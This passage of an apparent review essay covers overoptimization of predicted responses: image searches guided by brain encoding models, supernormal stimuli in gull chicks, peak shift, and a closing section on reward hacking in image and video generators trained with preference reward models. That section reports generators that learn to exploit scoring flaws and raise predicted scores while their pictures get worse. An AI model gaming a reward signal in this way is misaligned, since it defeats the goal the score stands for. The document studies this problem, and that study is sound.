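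The equal responses in inferotemporal cortex came from very different pictures. At one site, DeePSim's search ended with a brown curved surface, while BigGAN's ended with a bird-like creature on grass. Both images produced about the same firing. The bird's neck had a curved edge like the one in the DeePSim image, so the neuron probably responded to that edge, and BigGAN added the rest of the bird and the grass.

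The researchers looked for such shared features across sites by mapping which parts of the images best predicted firing. The two maps for one site had a median correlation of 0.13, versus about zero for maps from different sites. Final images from the same site were also only slightly more similar overall (0.414) than mismatched pairs (0.397). These results fit the idea that neurons respond to local features that can appear in many different pictures, but the evidence for a shared feature is weak at most individual sites.

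The tie in inferotemporal cortex also depends on when the researchers counted spikes. DeePSim's images produced more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds, and BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds onwards. A score based only on the later period would probably have favoured BigGAN.

### Why artificial units favour texture

Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on units inside image-recognition networks. DeePSim's images produced higher activations in every layer they tested, with both evolutionary and gradient searches. The gap was smaller in deeper layers but remained in the final layer, where each unit represents an object category. The pattern also held in a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained for robustness.

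If inferotemporal neurons respond equally to both kinds of image but the units used to model them respond more to the texture-like kind, a search through an encoding model could add unnatural texture that raises the predicted response more than the measured one. This is a plausible source of the false gains described in the previous section. But Wang and Ponce tested individual units, not encoding models fitted to these neurons, and the fitted weights might weaken or strengthen the preference for texture.

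Noise and limited recording time could also explain the contrast between neurons and units, by keeping a search with a real neuron from making full use of DeePSim's flexibility. This would matter most in inferotemporal cortex, where DeePSim searches took 22 rounds on average to achieve most of their gain, compared with 14 in V4 and 10 in V1. With more time or less noise, DeePSim might have performed best there too. Adding realistic noise to the artificial units and limiting the number of rounds would test this explanation.

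DeePSim may also have an advantage with artificial networks because it learned to reconstruct pictures from the internal activity of CaffeNet, a recognition network. Its codes therefore describe pictures using CaffeNet's features. Other recognition networks probably use similar features, but the brain may not.

Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the generators differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent, and that they didn't isolate which difference matters. They argue that if DeePSim were simply easier to steer, it would have done better in every brain area. That is a good reason to reject ease of steering as the whole explanation, though it could still explain part of DeePSim's advantage. Researchers could separate the causes by changing one property of a generator at a time. For now, the labels "texture" and "object" describe how the images look, and we can't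 be sure that the neurons and units are responding to that difference.

### Guided diffusion for monkey V4

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared guided diffusion with an ordinary gradient search that used only a smoothness prior. They used two kinds of encoding model for neurons in monkey V4, one with features from a robustified ResNet-50 and one that learned its features directly from the recordings. For 90 neurons, they optimized images using one set of models and predicted the neurons' responses using a separately trained set.

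| Model used for the search | Model used for the check | Gradient search | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | ResNet features | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet features | Learned features | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Learned features | Learned features | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Learned features | ResNet features | 4.42 | 5.50 |

When the second model was of a different kind, diffusion raised its predicted response by 19 or 24 per cent, depending on which kind was used for the search. This suggests that the prior blocked some quirks of the model used for the search, but it clearly didn't block all of them. The models with ResNet features predicted an average response of 11.76 to diffusion images made through their own kind of model, but only 5.50 to those made through the other kind. Some of that gap may reflect real features of the neurons that only one kind of model captured.

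Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expected the diffusion images to excite real neurons at least as well as images from the gradient search, but they didn't show the new images to monkeys. They used existing recordings of responses to 48 images optimized earlier with the ResNet-based model and to some control photographs. The model with learned features predicted these responses better than the ResNet-based model did. This supports their new encoding model but doesn't test guided diffusion.

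Stronger guidance raised the predicted response, and weaker guidance kept the images closer to photographs. A paper that shows images made at a single strength therefore presents only one of many possible trade-offs between the two. Speed is a clearer benefit of the method, which took 46 seconds per image on average instead of 219.

### BrainDiVE and human visual areas

Luo and colleagues' method, BrainDiVE, uses encoding models to guide the image generator Stable Diffusion. They fitted these models to the Natural Scenes Dataset using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion normally follows a text prompt, but they left the prompt empty so that only the predicted brain response would steer the picture.

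For each type of region, the researchers generated 1,000 images and used a classifier to sort the 100 with the highest predicted responses into faces, places, bodies, words and food. For two participants, the classifier placed an average of 77 and 79 per cent of these images in the region's preferred category, compared with 53 and 64 per cent of the 100 photographs that had drawn the strongest measured responses.

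This doesn't show that the generated images would excite the regions more. A photograph of a crowded kitchen may strongly excite a face region because it contains one small face, and the classifier may still label it as food. The classifier was also a CLIP-type network trained on the same collection of captioned pictures as the network inside the encoding model, so the two may share some errors about what a face looks like.

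Luo and colleagues also asked people to compare images made for the FFA with images made for the occipital face area, an earlier region that responds to parts of faces. For one participant's brain, raters chose the images for the occipital area as having more abstract shapes or lines in 80 per cent of their answers, and the images for the FFA in 6 per cent. For the photographs that excited the two regions most, the figures were nearly equal, at 24 and 21 per cent. BrainDiVE may have brought out a real difference that is hard to see in ordinary photographs, or exaggerated a small error in the encoding models. Human raters can't tell which, because they judge the pictures, not the brain's response. Luo and colleagues reported no new brain recordings that could settle the question.

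### NeuroVolve and a test in the amygdala

The third method does include a brain test. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used a frozen network to turn a starting photograph into 12,288 numbers that describe its content. A gradient search changed these numbers to raise the predicted response, and a frozen diffusion model turned the result into a picture. The gradient doesn't pass through the diffusion model, so the search takes less computation. But the final picture's predicted response may differ from the one the search reached, so the researchers checked the pictures with a second encoding model.

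For six visual regions, the second model usually predicted higher responses to the optimized images than to the best photographs. Those images would be superstimuli if the predictions were right, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure responses to them. They tested a different target, the amygdala, a brain structure that plays a central role in emotion and isn't mainly visual.

Six new people saw five sets of 65 images in an fMRI scanner. Three sets were photographs whose predicted amygdala responses were the highest, the lowest, and the closest to zero. The researchers made the other two sets by optimizing the near-zero photographs for a high or a low response. Optimizing for a high response mostly produced faces with strong expressions, and optimizing for a low one produced buildings and vehicles.

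The images optimized for a high response drew significantly stronger measured responses than the photographs they started from, but not stronger than those to the best photographs (p = 0.87). The images optimized for a low response did not draw significantly weaker responses than their starting photographs, although the photographs with the lowest predicted responses did. Chen and colleagues stopped each search early, at 95 per cent of the predicted change, to keep the images varied. A longer search might have produced slightly stronger effects, but the lack of any advantage over the best photographs matches what Gu and colleagues found with BigGAN in the FFA.

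The scans also show an effect that probably comes from the generator. In V4 and some neighbouring areas, both sets of optimized images drew stronger responses than the matching sets of photographs. One search raised the predicted amygdala response and the other lowered it, so the amygdala target can't easily explain an increase in both. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures had brighter colours and stronger textures.

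The optimized images differ from the starting photographs both in content and in having passed through the generator, so a difference in brain response between them could come from either. Comparing the two optimized sets with each other avoids this problem, and the measured amygdala responses to those sets differed strongly. Future experiments could also run the starting photographs through the generator without optimizing them and use the results as controls.

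### Where a face in the picture comes from

Bladon and Bent object that a generator's prior makes optimized images hard to interpret, since a face may reflect what the generator can draw rather than what the encoding model predicts. Suppose a pattern of circles has a predicted FFA response of 3.0 and a face has 2.8, but the generator is 1,000 times as likely to produce the face. By the formula for guided diffusion, the prior gives the face an advantage of $\ln(1000) \approx 6.9$ and the prediction gives the circles an advantage of $0.2\gamma$, so the search favours the face unless $\gamma$ is above about 35. Someone who sees only the final picture would conclude that the model predicts the strongest response to a face, even though it predicts a stronger one to circles.

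Different generators can also lead to different conclusions about the same region. Luo and colleagues compared FFA images from their method, BrainDiVE, with those from NeuroGen, an earlier method by Gu and colleagues that searches BigGAN's categories. NeuroGen's images contained more animal faces, and BrainDiVE's contained more human ones. BigGAN learned its categories from ImageNet, which has many breeds of dog but very few categories of people, so the animal faces may be due more to ImageNet than to the FFA's preferences. A generator can also be unable to produce what a region prefers. For example, Gu and colleagues' images for word areas had no legible text.

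To avoid this problem, Bladon and Bent searched TRIBE v2 without a generator and still found parts of faces for the FFA. They call this search "prior-free", which is slightly too strong, because they worked at low resolution and penalized strong fine texture. But a smoothness penalty contains no information about eyes or noses, so the face parts must have come from the encoding model, including the video network that supplies its features. This is good evidence that TRIBE v2 associates the FFA with faces.

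Their result for the parahippocampal place area was much less recognizable. All five searches produced mostly horizontal and diagonal lines that didn't clearly look like a scene or a building. By contrast, the classifier labelled 97 to 100 per cent of BrainDiVE's top images for place-selective areas as places. The two studies used different encoding models, so the generator may not be the only reason for the difference, but a generator trained on photographs could easily turn a preference for straight lines into a picture of a room.

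Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, give the clearest example of what a strong prior could hide. They trained networks from scratch to predict fMRI responses, then optimized images without a natural-image prior because they worried that one would misrepresent the model. For the FFA, the optimized images contained face-like forms made of overlapping circles. They then removed every photograph containing a person from the data and trained a second network. For the two FFA voxels they illustrated, this network's optimized images showed concentric circles.

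When Khosla and Wehbe analysed which parts of photographs raised the predicted response, the two networks looked similar, with 2,192 voxels selective for heads in the first and 1,935 in the second. A search with a strong face prior might have produced a face for both networks and hidden the difference between them. The circles may not be a mistake, since Khosla and Wehbe note that earlier studies found strong FFA responses to concentric patterns. But they didn't measure responses to their own optimized images, so we don't know whether the circles or the face-like forms would excite the FFA more.

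### Choosing the strength of the prior

In the previous section's example, an image has a coarse pattern of strength $a$ and a fine texture of strength $b$, and the encoding model predicts a response of $\hat f = a + 3b$. Suppose contrast is limited so that $a + b$ can't exceed 2. Without a prior, the search puts all the contrast into texture, and the predicted response is 6. If a prior keeps $b$ at or below 0.01, its maximum in photographs, the highest predicted response is 2.02. The measured response depends on whether the neuron actually responds to the texture.

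| What the neuron responds to | Measured response without the prior | Measured response with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern only, $f = a$ | 0 | 1.99 |
| Both, as predicted, $f = a + 3b$ | 6 | 2.02 |

In the first case, the prior keeps the experiment from failing, but in the second, it keeps the researcher from finding an image that would have excited the neuron three times as much. Researchers can hardly tell the two cases apart using ordinary photographs. A researcher who chooses a strong prior is therefore betting that the large gains predicted outside the range of photographs are mostly false.

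Relying on a strong prior seems reasonable for getting one reliably strong response with little scanner time, but it is a poor way to find out what a neuron prefers, especially in V1 and V4, where Wang and Ponce's texture-like images drew more firing. A strong prior also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Chen and colleagues warn that even their search, which decodes every image through a diffusion model, may exploit prediction errors.

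Running the search at several guidance strengths would show whether a face appears only when the prior is strong. Generating images without guidance would show how often the generator produces faces anyway. These checks don't require a scanner, but they show only what the encoding model and the generator each contribute to the picture. An experimenter could test what excites the region by optimizing images through one FFA model with a weak prior and a strong one, then scanning the same people while they view both sets and the best photographs.

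## What a stronger response does and does not show

An optimized image can excite a neuron exactly as strongly as predicted and still not give the experimenter what they wanted ($V$), such as knowledge of the feature the neuron detects in everyday vision. One argument for expecting this gap between $f$ and $V$ has four steps:

1. A response evolved, or an animal learned it, because the cue that triggers it usually signals something useful.
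2. On ordinary inputs, the response is stronger when more of that useful thing is present.
3. Optimization produces inputs unlike those that shaped the response.
4. So the input that draws the strongest response need not contain more of the useful thing.

The conclusion is only "need not" because some responses stay reliable far outside their usual range. A kitchen scale that has only weighed flour will also weigh lead correctly. To find out whether responses in living things are as reliable, we can look at animal behaviour, where researchers can sometimes observe both the response and what it is supposed to track.

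### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A newly hatched gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In herring gulls and related species, the chick pecks mostly at a red spot near the tip. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports that in yellow-legged gulls, the number of pecks correlates closely with how often parents feed their chicks.

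In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Perdeck reported showing herring gull chicks a series of model heads. The chicks responded most strongly to a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which hardly resembled a gull. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus does.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the test on a closely related species. She also added the rod's features one at a time to a model of a normal head.

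| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Normal head | 10.4 |
| Head with the rod's thinness | 10.5 |
| Head with the rod's length | 11.1 |
| Head with the rod's red colour | 13.9 |
| Head with the rod's white stripes | 17.1 |
| Striped rod | 20.9 |

The four separate increases add up to 10.9 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5. The chicks seem to add up features without checking whether the features make up a gull, so an object with all the right features can draw more pecks than any real parent. The stripes contributed most, although no gull has three white stripes on its bill.

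The evidence for the rod's famous advantage is mixed. In another of Ross-Smith's experiments, the rod drew 22.0 pecks and the normal head 20.1, which was not a significant difference. She suggests that chicks respond almost as strongly as they can once a model has several of the rod's features, but this can't explain the high score for the normal head, which had none of them. The response also has limits, since chicks pecked most at rods about 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and less at much thinner or thicker ones.

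Tinbergen's best-known gull experiment, on the colour of the spot, needed a correction. In his original data, published in 1948, chicks pecked most at a model with a black spot. He later attributed this to having shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, tested this explanation. The red-spotted model drew the most pecks when they showed all the models equally often, but not when they showed it more often than the others, because the chicks lost interest in it. Tinbergen's guess was therefore roughly right, although he never ran the experiment he later described. An essay by ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's accounts departed from his data over the years (abstract reproduced on a blog by Machteld, 2013).

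It is also unclear why chicks peck at the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it looked like a parent's bill seen from below, as a chick crouching in the nest might first see it. Ross-Smith tested this with a model showing that view, and chicks pecked at it about as often as at a normal head. She leans towards the explanation that the rod's red colour and stripes resemble the segmented worms parents bring, but she couldn't rule out that the response is an accidental by-product of the chick's nervous system. The rod is neither a parent nor a worm, so pecking at it clearly doesn't help the chick. But if biologists still disagree about what the chick is responding to, we should expect it to be even harder to work out what a neuron responds to.

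Ross-Smith also points out that a parent with a striped bill might raise its chicks less successfully. Pecking at such a high rate uses energy, and a very attractive bill could distract a chick from the food. The chick would then peck more but get less of the food that pecking evolved to secure.

Exaggerating a signal doesn't always strengthen the response. Cuckoo chicks grow up in other birds' nests, and biologists have often explained their intense begging calls as supernormal stimuli. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played these calls to barn swallows and expected them to bring more food. The swallows did not bring more, and the males brought less. A search guided by measured responses would have discarded these calls early.

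### Responses that peak beyond the rewarded stimulus

Gull chicks peck at the rod without any training. Animals can also learn to respond most strongly to a stimulus that never brought a reward. Psychologists call this peak shift, and Ross-Smith traces it to a 1959 study by Hanson.

*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* explains the effect with pigeons. An experimenter rewards a pigeon for responding to a light of one colour and trains it not to respond to a light of another. The pigeon generalizes from both lessons, so it is also inclined to respond to colours near the first and to hold back from colours near the second. If both tendencies follow bell-shaped curves of width $w$, the pigeon's response to wavelength $x$ is

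$$R(x) = e^{-(x-s_+)^2/2w^2} - k\,e^{-(x-s_-)^2/2w^2},$$

where $s_+$ is the rewarded wavelength, $s_-$ the unrewarded one and $k$ the relative strength of the inhibition.

The first curve peaks at $s_+$, so it is flat there. The inhibition is still weakening with distance from $s_-$, so the total response keeps rising a little beyond $s_+$. If the experimenter rewards 550 nanometres but not 530, with $w = 20$ and $k = 0.5$, the response is strongest at about 556 nanometres, a colour the pigeon never saw in training.

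The shift depends on which stimuli are used in training. According to *When time matters*, no shift should occur when unrewarded stimuli lie at equal distances on both sides of the rewarded one, because their effects cancel. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* reports only weak evidence of a shift in people trained on a single cue, with no second cue to distinguish it from.

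Peak shift gives limited support to the step from ordinary to unusual inputs. The pigeon can respond correctly to both training lights and still respond most strongly to a different one. But its responses weaken again soon after the peak, and the shifted peak may not be a mistake. If the true rule were "longer wavelengths bring more reward", 556 nanometres would deserve a stronger response than 550. The training examples don't settle which rule is correct. Some people appear to infer a rule of this kind, while others respond to whatever resembles the rewarded stimulus. One explanation of peak shift in humans is that the average combines the two groups.

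### What a firing neuron stands for

Researchers can check whether a rod contains food, but they have no similar check on what a neuron's firing means. Many researchers who evolve images take the image that excites a neuron most to show what its firing means. Xiao and Kreiman, for example, write that typical experiments are likely to miss stimuli that a neuron "truly prefers".

*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, by Olivia Rose and three colleagues (2021), gives a reason for this view. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates and should use all of it, so its highest rates should mark the features it encodes. The researchers ran about 250 closed-loop searches in two monkeys, at sites in V4, in inferotemporal cortex and near the border of V1, then asked what the final images had in common.

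First they measured complexity. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, and a simple picture needs fewer of them, so they calculated the share of the available patterns that each picture required.

| Pictures | Median share of patterns needed |
|---|---|
| Striped patches, a standard test for V1 | 0.001 |
| Textures at the start of the search | 0.033 |
| Evolved images | 0.16 |
| Generator images from shuffled codes | 0.22 to 0.23 |
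| ImageNet photographs | 0.49 |

The researchers made the shuffled images by randomly reordering the numbers in the evolved images' codes. The evolved images were simpler than the shuffled ones, so their level of complexity wasn't just what the generator tends to produce. Rose and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode features about as complex as parts of objects. They treat this estimate as an upper limit, because the pictures were often larger than the area a neuron responds to and most recordings combined several neurons.

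They then compared the evolved images with what the monkeys chose to look at. Each monkey viewed 5,223 photographs for one second each and could move its eyes freely. The researchers cut out the patch around the first spot it looked at. For comparison, they cut patches from the same positions in other photographs, where the monkey had not been looking. A recognition network then scored how similar the patches were to the evolved images. These are the results for one monkey:

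| | Patches it looked at | Patches it did not look at |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved images | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Images from shuffled codes | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Evolved images were closer than shuffled ones to the patches the monkey looked at, and fewer than 0.2 per cent of random regroupings of the images gave a difference that large. Rose and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons encode features that matter to the animal's behaviour.

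The other column of the table weakens that conclusion, because evolved images were also closer than shuffled ones to the patches the monkey did not look at, by the same 0.03. In the second monkey, both differences were 0.02. So evolved images look more like pieces of photographs in general than shuffled ones do, but these scores show no special resemblance to the pieces that attract a monkey's gaze.

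The better evidence comes from a network that labelled the contents of each picture. It found animals more often in evolved images than in shuffled ones, and more often in patches the monkeys looked at than in other patches. But it also found furniture more often in the evolved images, and the monkeys tended not to look at furniture. We can conclude at most that some of these neurons respond strongly to animal-like features and that monkeys like to look at animals.

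The opposing view is that a neuron's peak response is weak evidence of what it does in natural vision. If photographs never drive a neuron above 60 spikes per second and an evolved image drives it to 100, the neuron contributes to everyday sight only through responses of 60 or below. The evolved image might show the same feature in a purer form, but it might also add something that photographs rarely contain.

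Other parts of the brain also read many neurons at once. Suppose neuron A fires at a rate of $u + v$ and neuron B at $u + 2v$, where $u$ is how round an object is and $v$ is how red it is. If A fires at 10, the object could be very round and slightly red ($u = 8$, $v = 2$) or the reverse ($u = 2$, $v = 8$). B fires at 12 in the first case and 18 in the second, so the two rates together determine both properties. A search for the image that most excites A would end with something very round and very red, and an experimenter might call A a tomato detector. Rose and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a neuron specialized for one pattern can still help the brain recognize objects that don't contain it.

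I think the evolved image is a strong clue about which features raise a neuron's firing. To determine what the neuron is for, researchers need to run further experiments, changing one feature at a time.

### Testing for the feature itself

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for human fMRI in *From Activation to Specificity*. Their program, BrainTRACE, starts from a concept such as surfing. It generates pictures of the concept, pictures of related things such as a beach or a wave, and copies of the first set with the concept edited out and the rest mostly intact. An encoding model then predicts each voxel's response.

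Each voxel gets a specificity score, which can be written as

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\bar r_{\text{concept}} - \bar r_{\text{top 10}}\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x_i) - \max_j r(x_{ij})\big)\Big].$$

The first difference compares the average response to the concept with the average response to the ten related pictures that excite the voxel most. The second compares each picture $x_i$ with whichever of its edited copies $x_{ij}$ excites the voxel most. A voxel that responds to water would have a high average response to surfing but a low specificity score, because the edited pictures still contain the sea.

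For each of 260 concepts, an existing method picked the 100 voxels with the highest predicted response to pictures of the concept. In one person, 73.4 per cent of the resulting regions responded strongly to the concept but had a negative specificity score. When BrainTRACE chose the voxels by specificity instead and withheld weak candidates, the figure fell to 23 per cent.

Golbari and colleagues call the failures false positives, which is fair if the claim is that the region represents only surfing. But the test is strict. Suppose a voxel's response to surfing is one standard deviation above its average response to related pictures. The top ten of 100 related pictures will average about 1.7 standard deviations above that same average, so the first part of the score is about −0.7, even though the voxel responds more strongly to surfing than to most related pictures.

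Most of the responses were also predictions for pictures that no one had been shown in a scanner. For some concepts, the researchers could check against measured responses to real photographs. Among the 50 best concepts, regions chosen by the older method averaged −0.44 against related pictures in the predicted data but 0.27 in the measured data. BrainTRACE's regions scored higher in both, at 0.62 and 0.71. So choosing regions by specificity helps, but the 73 per cent failure rate shouldn't be read as a measurement of the brain.

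BrainTRACE tests pictures of named concepts, but its approach would also suit evolved images. If a search for images that excite the FFA ends with a face, an experimenter could keep the colours and curves, remove the face and measure the response again. Bladon and Bent caution that their own optimized image's high score doesn't mean that TRIBE v2 treats it as a face "in any everyday sense".

### From firing to perception

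The claims that an image excites a neuron, that it changes what a person sees, and that it changes what they want each need their own evidence. Measured responses in monkeys and mice provide plenty of support for the first. The first doesn't imply the second, since Guo and colleagues shifted firing in a monkey with changes to photographs that people could hardly see.

Larger changes do alter what people report. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks to modify photographs of nine kinds of animal. They limited the total change to $\lVert\delta\rVert \le 30$, on a scale where two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30, if spread evenly, shifts each colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps between black and white. A shift that size is visible, but random noise of the same size doesn't stop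 people from recognizing the picture.

The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine animals. When a robustified ResNet-50 designed the changes to the pictures to disrupt recognition, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. Changes of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had very little effect.

The researchers also tried to change pictures of each animal so that people would see a particular other animal. With the robustified network, people chose the intended animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the intended animal, with the same limit on the total change, didn't work at all. The method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media (55 per cent) and on random noise (70 per cent), though some of the pictures made from noise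 were unconvincing.

The network was an imperfect guide to human vision. Disrupting people's answers took about twice as much change to the image as disrupting a second network of the same type to the same degree. Gaziv and colleagues also say that the network may miss some effective changes and predict others that don't work.

The experiment shows that the robustified network had found features that people use to recognize animals, but I'm not sure that the images fooled anyone. If the program has painted a bird's beak and feathers onto a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable description of the picture. The participants also had to pick one of nine animals, so we don't know whether they saw a convincing bird or a strange dog with something birdlike about it. The experiment involved no brain recordings, so it can't show which neurons were responsible for the effect.

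### From perception to memory and choice

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, optimized images for something further from vision, the chance that a person will remember them. They used MemNet, a network that predicts how memorable a picture is, and the image generator BigGAN. Instead of searching for one image at a time, they looked for a single direction $\theta$ in the generator's code space that would change the score of any image by a chosen amount $\alpha$:

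$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(A(G(z + \alpha\theta)) - A(G(z)) - \alpha\big)^2\Big],$$

where $A$ is MemNet's score and the average runs over many codes, categories of object and values of $\alpha$.

To test the result, the researchers showed people a stream of pictures for 600 milliseconds each and asked them to press a key when one repeated. Repeats appeared after 34 to 139 other pictures. People recognized more repeats with each increase in $\alpha$ from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. The log odds of recognition rose by 1.92 per unit of $\alpha$, or 0.77 over the whole range. If half of people recognize an image at the lowest setting, about 68 per cent would recognize it at the highest.

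Optimizing a prediction succeeded here, and the images didn't become noticeably more artificial as $\alpha$ rose. But the researchers tested only modest optimization. Human memory was still improving at the highest $\alpha$ they tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether stronger optimization would have raised MemNet's score without helping memory.

The optimized images often had a larger, more central object and brighter colours. To see how much size mattered, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained a second version only to enlarge the object, by roughly as much as the first had. This version raised the log odds by about 0.18 over its full range, less than a quarter of the original effect. MemNet had evidently captured more than size, though the two versions used different images.

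The researchers repeated the procedure with networks that predict how beautiful a picture is and how positive an emotion it evokes. Both predicted scores rose, and the pictures changed in plausible ways, with softer backgrounds and bluer skies. But no one asked people whether the new pictures were more beautiful or made them feel better. People remembered the "beautiful" images somewhat better in the memory test, but that test did not measure whether they liked them.

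None of these experiments shows that an image optimized for a brain response changes what a person wants or chooses. Chen and colleagues raised the measured response of the amygdala, but a stronger response there could accompany fear, interest or pleasure. The gull chick experiment comes closer to showing this because it measured behavior, the chicks' pecking at the rod. But Tinbergen and Perdeck found the rod by trying out models, not by optimizing a brain response, and pecking harder at one object than another isn't the same as choosing it.

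A direct test would be fairly simple in monkeys. Researchers could put an evolved image beside the photograph that excites the same neuron most, then record which one the monkey looks at longer or presses a lever to see again. They would also need to include equally unfamiliar images that don't excite the neuron, since a monkey may look at the evolved image just because it is strange.

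## Image generators trained on predicted human preference

When Goetschalckx and colleagues optimized images for memorability, they raised the predicted score only modestly, and people remembered the images better. Developers of image generators optimize predicted scores much harder, adjusting the generator's weights over hundreds or thousands of training steps. This makes overoptimization much more likely.

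### Fitting a model to people's choices

To collect data for a reward model, developers show people two pictures made from the same text prompt and ask which one they prefer. The reward model gives each picture $x$ for prompt $c$ a score $r(x,c)$, which plays the part of $\hat f$ in the earlier notation. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses the first picture:

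$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimize the average of

$$L = -\log P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,r(x_l,c) - r(x_w,c)}\big),$$

where $x_w$ is the picture the person chose and $x_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is 0.05 if the chosen picture leads by 3, but 3.05 if it trails by 3, so confident mistakes dominate the fitting.

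The loss depends only on differences between the scores of pictures for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The choices therefore don't establish whether a sunset with a score of 0.8 is better than a street sign, made for a different prompt, with a score of 0.6.

Like encoding models, most preference predictors start from a pretrained network. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several common ones. HPSv2 and PickScore were made by further training CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, to fit human preferences. ImageReward builds on a similar network called BLIP.

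These predictors vary a lot in accuracy. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often four of them favoured the picture people had chosen. Unmodified CLIP did so 60 per cent of the time, HPS 73 per cent, and two newer models, ICT and HP, about 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same research group had developed ICT and one of the two test collections, so ICT's score may be somewhat inflated.

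### Two ways to train the generator

Most of the generators in these experiments are diffusion models or flow models. A flow model learns from mixtures of a photograph $x_0$ and random noise $x_1$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and predicts the difference $x_1 - x_0$. To make a picture, a program starts from pure noise and follows that prediction backwards in small steps.

One way to train such a generator is to pass the reward's gradient back through these steps. If $x(z,c;\theta)$ is the picture that a generator with weights $\theta$ makes from noise $z$ and prompt $c$, the gradient of the average score is

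$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x(z,c;\theta),c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x,c)\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_x r$ is the same kind of pixel gradient as in activation maximization, and the other factor converts it into changes to the weights. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so a method called DRaFT-K passes the gradient through only the last $K$ steps, and Ba and colleagues used $K = 2$.

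The alternative is reinforcement learning, which needs only the score and not its gradient. It can therefore use a score that isn't differentiable, such as whether a text-reading program finds the requested words in the picture. In a popular version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator makes $G$ pictures for one prompt, and each picture gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

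Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to pictures with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. Flow models normally follow a fixed path from noise to picture, so researchers add a little randomness to each step to give training probabilities to adjust.

Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis that methods using the reward's gradient are more prone to hacking. This is plausible, since the gradient gives the direct route to exploiting the predictor's weaknesses. But reinforcement learning also finds those weaknesses, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including images the predictor overrates.

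### What reward hacking looks like

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Training on scores from an object detector, or from a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, produced simpler, less varied pictures with the object in the middle. With every score they tried, the generator also made structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

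*AutoRubric-T2I* describes other predictors that give too much credit for bright lighting, strong contrast, sharp detail and the presence of people. It shows a picture that scores highly on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, but doesn't follow its prompt. To find out why training doesn't remove the structural errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible errors. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs. ImageReward did better, scoring the clean picture higher in 133 pairs and tying in 7. Training a generator on HPS therefore does little to discourage extra arms, and may encourage them if they come with brighter colours.

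### Higher scores and worse pictures

The most direct evidence comes from *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, in which Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the video generator Cosmos2.5 with two existing methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO. The training used scores from VideoAlign, which rates visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. After 256 rounds, both methods had raised the predicted score, but human voters who compared videos side by side, without knowing which model had made them, preferred those from the original Cosmos2.5. DanceGRPO's videos had garish colours, and FlowGRPO's were blurry and jittery.

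Ye and colleagues collected about 9,600 comparisons across all their experiments from 15 voters, all of them researchers. Researchers' tastes may differ from the public's, but these voters were judging obvious defects.

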